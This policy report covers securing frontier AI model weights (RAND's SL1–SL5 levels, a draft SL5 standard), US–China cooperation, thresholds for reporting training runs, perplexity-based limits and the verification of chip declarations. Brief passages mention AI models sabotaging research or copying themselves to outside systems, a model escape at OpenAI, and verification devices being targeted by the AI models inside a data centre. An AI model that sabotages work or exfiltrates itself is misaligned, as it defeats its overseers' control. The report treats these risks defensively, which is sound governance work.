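Experts disagreed little about SL1 and SL2, but more as the levels rose. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and a treaty that named them would carry the same uncertainty.

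### From a scale to a standard

RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into something a company could build to. Its participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

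*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for SL5. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. It mainly covers requirements that a company has to start work on early, such as those for buildings and chips, and adds them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s general catalogue of security controls.

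**Sites.** Everything runs on a network with no outside connection. "Weight enclaves" on this network hold the models and run only tested and signed code. Each enclave must sit in one building and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that prevent one person from following another in.

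The single-building rule could hinder developers, who increasingly want to spread a training run over several sites. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may be impossible if the sites can exchange large files only by courier. They list as an open question whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state attacker.

AI chips would need to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer or had physical access to the hardware. Current chips fall short because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell generation depends partly on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attack. New security features take years to design, so companies that want them in 2029 have to persuade chipmakers now to add them.

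**Staff.** The draft grades employees by how much access they have to the weights, and requires two people for critical operations. Private companies cannot vet employees as governments can, and the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defences to a later version.

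RAND has become more optimistic about securing sites that run trained models. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible", but in August 2026 its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented an SL5 design for such sites, with strict partitions and one-way data links. IFP reports that a trial site would cost an estimated $37–50 million and a large one $277–345 million, and quotes RAND's view that builders could use existing chips. A trial site would cost less than training GPT-4 did. The design does not solve the problem of securing training, which needs far more chips and constant changes to the code.

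### What governments and companies have done

The US government's own guidance lags behind. IFP, referring to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, still says that NIST's CAISI and the National Security Agency should develop guidelines on weight theft. Until they do, companies can draw on NIST's general catalogues, which give little guidance on protecting a file that is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and must be in constant use.

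In the 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies' security levels were not publicly stated anywhere and gave only her own estimate. RAND's experts believed that many organisations already had much of what the lower levels require. If IFP is right that well-resourced state attackers can already steal weights, the leading companies must be below SL4. IFP also says that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5.

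Companies do publish security designs. For example, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, published a paper on confidential computing. But the paper covers only the time when a model is answering a question, and it explicitly excludes insecure backups. It explains how one defence should work but doesn't show whether a given site has it.

To speed up progress, IFP proposes that defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility at SL4 or SL5. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers would donate the hardware for a pilot. A company with a particularly dangerous model could later move its weights there. Officials could also test new models in the facility with less risk of an escape like OpenAI's in July 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues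 for a larger national programme with the same goal.

A prototype would show that the measures work together, but somebody would still have to make companies adopt them. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health sectors and found that successful regimes have capable institutions, requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The security levels supply a draft of the requirements. The other three would be harder to create between countries than within one.

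### Why an agreement might need a shared level

If the United States and China limited training runs to 10^27 FLOP, a criminal group could evade the limit by stealing an existing model. The group would not need a training run, so inspectors watching for large runs would not notice it, and it could use the model with far fewer chips than training would take.

Weight security could also make inspection easier to accept. Companies and governments fear that inspectors or their instruments will carry off secrets. If hardware limits how much data can leave the building, inspectors can take very little with them. Some verification schemes already depend on such protection. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even encrypted, and everything else depends on guards and access controls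 being in place.

These two purposes call for different levels. SL3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees, whom the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear. If each country promised to keep its unreleased frontier models at SL3, both could go on spying on each other, which makes the promise much easier to accept. But preventing either country from stealing the other's models takes SL4 or SL5, and by agreeing to those levels, each government would be helping to block its own spies.

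### How rivals could share security methods

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas: ways to verify claims, shared protocols and good practice, research infrastructure, and methods for testing models. It considers whether working together in each area could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. It judges cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and testing.

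Bucknall and colleagues class standards for securing weights as protocols. They argue that rivals give nothing away by writing down what both already know, and that a written standard, unlike a shared computer, offers no opening for sabotage. They suggest that countries share only high-level standards, while each company keeps its actual defences secret. They point to international encryption standards, which countries developed together and then built into their own separate systems.

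Sharing security designs with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Some of the security levels would be just as simple and safe to explain. For example, anyone can understand a cap on the data that can leave the room, and it reveals nothing about the models inside.

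The favourable rating fits the lower levels much better than the higher ones. SL1 to SL3 mostly require known good practice, but much of what SL4 and SL5 require does not exist yet or is known mainly to intelligence agencies. Bucknall and colleagues also include joint research on new encryption methods and secure hardware for AI models under this heading. This development work carries more of the risks they associate with infrastructure.

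#### Helping the other side to lock its doors

IFP's plan relies partly on US spying, which better security at Chinese sites would make harder. Satellite images could still show a new building and its power lines, but US agencies would find it harder to learn what was running inside. Better security at US sites would likewise hinder Chinese spying, and China probably has more to lose because US companies are ahead. IFP presents weight security as a way to stop China from quickly erasing the US lead, so Beijing could reasonably see a common standard at SL5 as a request to help preserve that lead.

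Declaring a level is also risky, because a government that said its best site was at SL3 would be telling foreign intelligence services that the site could not withstand a state attack. Governments could instead declare only that all their sites meet an agreed minimum. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research into ways for a third party to check security measures without seeing the weights, along the lines of nuclear safeguards inspections. Even then, an inspector who toured the site would learn something about its locks and cameras.

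#### Whose chips are safe?

RAND's SL5 limits a company to hardware it develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. The United States and China would not agree on which sources qualify. Chinese companies have good reason to worry about hidden functions in American chips, and US export controls make it hard for them to get the most secure new chips. A joint standard would therefore have to describe what a chip must do and let each country choose its suppliers.

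An agreement would also have to specify who is responsible for securing weights on rented machines. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. If that is right, the weights of the best Chinese model were for a time in a building that neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government controlled. Neither the US nor China could promise SL3 at such a site without help from its owner and Thailand.

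### Published weights

None of this applies to a model that anyone can download. RAND's report excludes such models because guarding particular copies is pointless once a model is public. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nearly all Chinese models can be downloaded, because Chinese companies publish weights to spread their models at home and abroad. They warn that Beijing would treat any pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States is also poorly placed to apply such pressure, since its own AI Action Plan encourages open models.

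How much is gained by securing US model weights depends on how far the US is ahead of China. If Chinese companies kept publishing their best models, IFP's estimate of the US lead implies that a freely available model would match even a perfectly protected US one after about eight months. Protection would still give defenders time to repair software and prepare defences, and a wider lead would give them more. But IFP says it is uncertain whether Chinese companies will publish models with the hacking abilities of Mythos. If they withhold those models, they will have weights to protect and therefore a reason to take an interest in RAND's levels.

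A shared standard could therefore start with which models need protection. RAND suggests that developers decide whether to publish a model by asking if its risks justify controlling access. Two governments could agree on that test and still disagree about a particular model. MacCarthy and Schonander also see room for joint work on making open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem. IFP describes some progress on it. Developers can leave a very small part of the data, such as material on dangerous viruses, out of training and get a model that is weak in that field but otherwise undamaged. But nobody can yet reliably prevent a user from training the missing knowledge back in.

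### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The copier needs only an account, not access to the weights. The White House accused China of this practice in April. A White House memorandum described by Fudan University asked agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence about such copying.

Distillation usually produces an imperfect copy. IFP calls the weights "the crown jewels" compared with what outsiders can learn from a model's answers, and notes that a small model benefits less from a large teacher. But it also cites a US industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, which is almost as long as the lead itself. The companies behind such an estimate have an interest in a high figure.

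Distillation could also undermine a limit on training. It lets a developer skip some of the most computation-heavy steps, so a model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP might perform nearly as well as one trained with more. RAND lists distillation as a method of theft and proposes limiting the number of questions per account, but determined copiers can open more accounts. A company can reduce the risk much further by restricting who may use a model. In July 2026, the US government was still limiting the more capable version of Mythos to approved American users, which left outsiders few answers to collect but also left most of the world without the model.

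Ideas are even harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the techniques behind AI progress and finds 44 ways of stealing them. These techniques are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. A rival could therefore reproduce a country's results even if the country's weights were secure, but it would need chips and a training run, and inspectors can look for both.

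### When secrecy gets in the way of inspection

The most secure data centres may be difficult to inspect. Many verification methods need extra equipment near the chips or regular measurements sent out of the building, but SL5 allows very little equipment, hardly any outgoing data and no unescorted visitors. IFP concludes that a data centre cannot be both fully verifiable and fully secure at SL5, because each verification device is another target for spies or the AI models inside. It therefore recommends building two prototypes, one designed for verification and the other for security, with as much verification in the second as is safe.

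The conflict between secrecy and inspection is probably milder for simple checks, such as counting chips on an escorted visit, which requires no permanent device. The draft SL5 standard might help with inspection, because its physical cap on outgoing data and its rule of one enclave per building would make it difficult to join several small sites into one large hidden training run. An inspector would need to confirm that the cap was real, which is easier than monitoring everything that passes through it. The conflict is more serious when inspectors need to find out what the chips are computing, and the parties would then have to accept either less certainty or more exposure.

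### The protocol on non-state actors

In May 2026, it looked as if the United States and China might take up part of this problem. During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) described the aim as keeping such groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

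Bessent did not say which of those two descriptions he meant, and they lead to different policies. Keeping a model out of a terrorist group's hands requires guarding the weights, and SL3 would be the obvious benchmark. Preventing the group from exploiting a model through an ordinary account requires screening customers and refusing dangerous requests. For open models, the first aim would mean not publishing them. A terrorist group can already download Kimi K3, whatever best practices Moonshot follows at its data centres.

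Semafor reported that American reactions did not follow party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. The details never came, and AI was not among the White House's headline results of 17 May, as summarised in the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. Two days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue on AI, but not a protocol.

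By September the announcements no longer mentioned the protocol. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), like the AI passages in the summit texts, mentions only the dialogue and the incident channel. Xi came closest to the protocol when he said the countries could guard together against malicious use. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com. In November, Bessent still spoke of exchanging best practices, but now for testing models before release and keeping humans in command.

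The two governments may be discussing the subject in private, and their exchange on testing could eventually cover how companies store the models they test. As of early December, neither had published a protocol or explained what happened to it. Open weights may be part of the reason, since in any serious protocol the governments would have to decide whether publishing a powerful model counts as letting non-state actors have it. A narrower protocol could avoid that dispute by covering only models that developers have chosen not to release. Each government would promise that its companies hold such models at SL3 or better, and would tell the other how it checks.

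## Reporting large and unusual training runs: the 2023 US rule and what followed

When a developer guards its model weights well, other governments may not learn that a powerful model exists until its release. They would find out sooner if developers had to report the training runs that produce such models. The United States began to set up a reporting requirement in October 2023 and abandoned it less than fifteen months later.

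### The order of October 2023

In an executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Each company would describe the training and how it was protected against attack, state who owned and held the weights, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23 operations. The drafters presumably thought a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large general one.

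Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. These reports were close to the declaration of chips that an inspector would want.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used a large cluster to train a model above 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would report such customers to the provider, which would then tell the department. If the White House is right that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on rented chips in Thailand, a rule like this might have revealed the run, but only if the service ultimately came from an American company.

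In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, published a draft rule for developers and cluster owners, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered the bureau's questions. The government could therefore have asked about a training run before it started. The draft also raised the minimum network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower links.

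Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* notes that the bureau expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies". Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties. The rule was still a draft when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order he signed in its place about sixteen months later.

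### What developers must report now

Trump's order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, classifies models by what they can do instead of how much computation went into them. Government agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The test's secrecy would also be a problem in an international agreement, because Beijing can estimate how much computation an American company has used but cannot apply a classified test.

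On 29 September 2026, the leading US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with independent auditors, develop "robust internal controls" and try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These promises concern how AI systems behave rather than which models the companies train.

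California and New York use the 10^26 figure to decide which developers their laws cover. A covered developer must publish safety information and report incidents, but it does not have to tell either state that a training run has begun.

The EU's AI Act does require the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The duty applies to models for the EU market, so a company that trained a model only for its own use elsewhere would probably not have to notify anyone.

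China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply when a company offers a service to the public. Providers of certain services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A large training run does not by itself trigger either duty.

### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate the computation in a run before it starts, using the formula C = 6ND. C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

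Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the EU threshold and just under the US one. Another two trillion tokens would put the training run over the US threshold too.

N includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many recent models are very large but use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, its training would take only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. A reporting form with only the total number of parameters would therefore be misleading.

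An outsider who knows nothing about the model can estimate its training compute from the chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 25,000 chips perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. They pass the EU threshold after about 12 days, so under the AI Act the developer should notify the Commission by about day 26, and arguably earlier, because it knew from its training plan that the model would pass the threshold.

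The 2023 order would not have required the owner of those chips to report the cluster. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10^20. A cluster a quarter of that size could train a reportable model in four months, and the government would have depended on the developer to report it.

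The order also did not specify the numerical precision at which companies should count operations, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a cluster of 60,000 would have exceeded the reporting threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit.

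### What would make a run unusual

Governments that agreed to report "unusual" training would first need to know what was planned. If a company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 chips, the run should take about 58 days. If the site is still drawing full power on day 100, either the run is larger than declared or the chips are being used for other work, and someone has to find out which. Large-scale training at an undeclared site would be easier to classify. But companies in the United States currently have no duty to declare their runs, so there are no required declarations to compare American runs against.

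A run of ordinary size could also produce an unexpectedly capable model. The natural baseline is the developer's own forecast, since developers can predict fairly well how capable a model will be at the end of the first stage of training. A rule could require them to file the forecast in advance and report any result far above it. The rule would have to specify how large a gap must be reported, and developers could avoid reporting by making their forecasts too high.

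Several parties could notice such events, though few have a duty to tell anyone.

| Who might notice | What they can see | What they may miss | Whom they would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The plan, the size of the run and the results | Very little | The European Commission under the AI Act; the US Commerce Department under the 2023 order |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the number of chips and the hours | What the chips are computing | The US Commerce Department under the 2023 order, for foreign customers only |
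| Power company | How much electricity a site uses, and when | Whether the chips are training a model or answering users | Nobody, unless a government asks |
| Whistleblower | Hidden runs and false declarations | Work in other teams or at other sites | State or federal authorities; the treaty's members under MIRI's proposal |

Developers know the most about their training runs but have the strongest reasons not to report them. A cloud provider is more independent, but it would lose business by reporting its customers, and it sees only part of a run that a customer splits among several providers. Some providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

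A large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 25,000 chips might use around 35 megawatts, as much as a small town. But serving chatbot users around the clock also takes a lot of power, so electricity use is more helpful for finding unknown sites than for determining what a known site is doing. Scher and colleagues propose using it to locate chips, along with supply-chain records, intelligence and inspections.

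A whistleblower can reveal intent, which meter readings and cloud bills do not show. California's law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but a secret training run may be neither. MIRI's proposed treaty would go further by offering rewards and legal protection to researchers who report forbidden projects.

The government that receives such a report would still need a way to pass it on. The US–China channel agreed on in September covers incidents, and a large training run that has harmed nobody is not an incident in the usual sense. Washington and Beijing would have to extend the channel to planned activity or set up a separate channel.

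### MIRI's threshold of 16 chips

The 2023 order applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require the registration and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Two standard AI servers hold that many, so the register would include numerous universities and small firms. MIRI wanted the threshold to be high enough that ordinary people would never cross it by accident, but low enough that unmonitored clusters could not add up to something dangerous. A single cluster of 16 H100s is no great threat by the treaty's own standard, since it would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

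The draft also avoids the 2023 order's problem with precision. It defines capacity partly as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision gets the same score.

The obvious way for a developer to get around such a threshold is to join small clusters together. In distributed training, each site trains on a different portion of the data and shares the resulting model updates with the others. The treaty counts machines as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second or if they work together on a task. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Developers generally considered ordinary connections too slow for training.

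MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines that assumption more closely. The treaty already prohibited distributed training, but the ban would be hard to enforce because if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. A MIRI researcher therefore reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator of training over the internet across many sites in various arrangements. The simulator extrapolates from the experiments to predict how good a model would be at untried scales.

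The results led MIRI to add a memory limit. A cluster would also need to register if its chips held more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. Under the original definition, a site could stay below the threshold with many slow chips that together had a lot of memory. For example, if each chip had an H100's memory and a quarter of its speed, a site could hold 64 of them under the speed limit but only 16 under the memory limit. MIRI estimates that, with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

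MIRI relies on other methods to find a network that somebody built anyway. The treaty's members would locate most existing chips at the start, leaving few to hide. The network's technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and a technician might reveal the secret. Inspectors who entered one site might also find traces of its connections to the others. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay hidden.

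This argument is fairly convincing for a frontier-scale run, provided the first step works, because inspectors can't tell how many chips are missing unless they know how many exist. It is weaker for a run just above the treaty's limit, which takes a hundredth of the computation of a 10^26 run and therefore far fewer sites and technicians. The simulation could also become outdated if researchers find better ways to train over slow connections.

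### When computation is a poor guide

All these thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. At IFP's tenfold rate, it would take 10^23. A regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering equally capable models.

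Some evidence suggests that better methods now matter more than additional chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study, between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal data on performance, computation and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

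METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Whatever the true figure, a government that tracked only the amount of computation would have missed most of the change.

#### Training after the main run

The formula C = 6ND describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers turned to this second stage after GPT-4, when pretraining runs had largely stopped growing. The change produced large gains in mathematics and programming. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,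 OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Counting reinforcement learning can make a model reportable. Suppose the trillion-parameter model above generates five trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains on all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so this stage adds 8 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The total rises from 9 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning and later modifications, and the EU counts cumulative computation. The 2023 order referred only to the computing power used to train a model, so whether it covered reinforcement learning was more open to argument.

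A developer can also apply more computation each time someone uses the model. If the model generates a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computation and may solve harder problems. Its weights do not change, so a training threshold does not apply, even if its answers improve.

### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist wants a measure closer to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction. With natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.69 means that the model typically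 assigns the right token a probability of about one half.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

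He also published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A model developer would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier rate, but only about seven weeks at the recent one. Regulators would therefore need safeguards ready before models entered the window.

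The steep fall may be partly an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement partly explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this and sees further evidence that progress is accelerating. He also points out that GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, did little better on this measure. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

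#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he shares Anthropic's own loss curve and offers to work on common measures. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so limiting it would encourage developers to get more out of that stage, which has its own safety problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that developers could spend a pause at the limit finding better ways to train.

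Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall (plausibly 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly since companies would respond to a cap by putting more effort into improvements it didn't limit. Halving the speed could still be valuable to governments that wanted time to prepare.

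#### Comparing figures from different companies

The figures are also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 14, a model that divides the passage into 20 tokens scores 0.70 and one that divides it into 28 scores 0.50, so the second would appear to be far past the limit. Developers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

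Choosing the test text would be harder. OpenAI used its own code, which it would be unlikely to share with Anthropic, let alone a Chinese company. Any shared text would have to stay out of every developer's training data, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. An inspector would also have to run the model on the text, or watch someone do so, and confirm that it was the developer's best model. Outsiders can put an upper bound on a developer's computation by counting its chips, but they have no comparable way to estimate a model's perplexity.

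### What companies let outsiders see

Pachocki acknowledges that his figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. Anthropic was more cautious when METR examined its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might speed up other developers' work, which is a reasonable concern.

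METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing, although they cannot check that part.

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data, which gave it grounds to question the company's account in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a jump in capability triggers a report to the government, this kind of disagreement will be common, and if the rule lets the developer decide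 when that has happened, reports may come late or not at all.

METR's terms would not be enough for a similar arrangement between rival governments. A Chinese official reading the assessment has to rely on an American organisation whose evidence an American company has edited. A joint US–Chinese team could inspect the evidence directly, but Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold it.

Governments could ask for less sensitive information instead. A notice might include only the site, the number of chips, the starting date and the size of the run to within a factor of three. Companies might still object to revealing their plans to another government, since under the 2024 draft only their own would have read the reports. But the notice would not include training methods, and the other government could compare it with the number of chips at the site and their power use.

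## Checking declarations about chips and their use: the verification schemes of 2025 and 2026

Suppose China tells the United States that one of its data centres holds 20,000 AI chips, and that from January to March it used them only to answer customers' questions. Before relying on this declaration, American officials would want to know that the chips are at the site, that they did the work China describes, and that China has no other large group of chips elsewhere. Researchers have proposed ways to check all three. Some need little more than permission to enter the building, while others depend on hardware that nobody has built yet.

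### Breaking a declaration into claims

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by MIRI, gives verifiers three tasks: find the chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a test result comes from the right model. It recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because only a few companies make the chips, and developers may be able to spread a training run over many buildings.

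*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by RAND researchers, covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months and treats verification much like a financial audit. The declared uses must be true, the known data centres must have no undeclared uses, and nobody may keep a large undeclared stock of chips. For example, 20,000 chips provide about 43 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could confirm 95% of those hours, the other 5% would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at the speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second used in earlier examples. That is three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but far too little for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a stricter limit requires inspectors to confirm a larger share of the chip-hours.

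The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each a largely independent way to find a violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | The other side may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has yet tested suitable devices thoroughly |
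| Analogue sensors | Power meters estimate total activity, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Cheats may be able to disguise one kind of work as another |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
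| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Any of these layers could in principle verify an agreement by itself, but the paper recommends combining them so that anyone cheating has to defeat several at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start soonest. The technical layers will probably remain easy to get around until researchers solve many problems.

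In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite deliberately assuming difficult conditions, in which training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training at one large site, methods improve quickly, and an agreement may have to cover secret military work. Verification would require simple monitoring devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where computers could examine the evidence without revealing it to either government.

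Harack and colleagues also judge that countries could verifiably share knowledge about AI risks today, within political limits, which is roughly what the US–China dialogue is for. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. The understanding on weapons that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting is therefore among the hardest kinds of agreement to verify.

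These three works come from Western institutions. Five days after Shenzhen, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a fourth, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, recomputed work under proof, and monitoring devices or a joint data centre under infrastructure. The paper also examines how to turn governance goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, "these chips ran only models on an agreed list" is specific enough to check, unlike "AI remains under human control".

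### Counting and sealing chips

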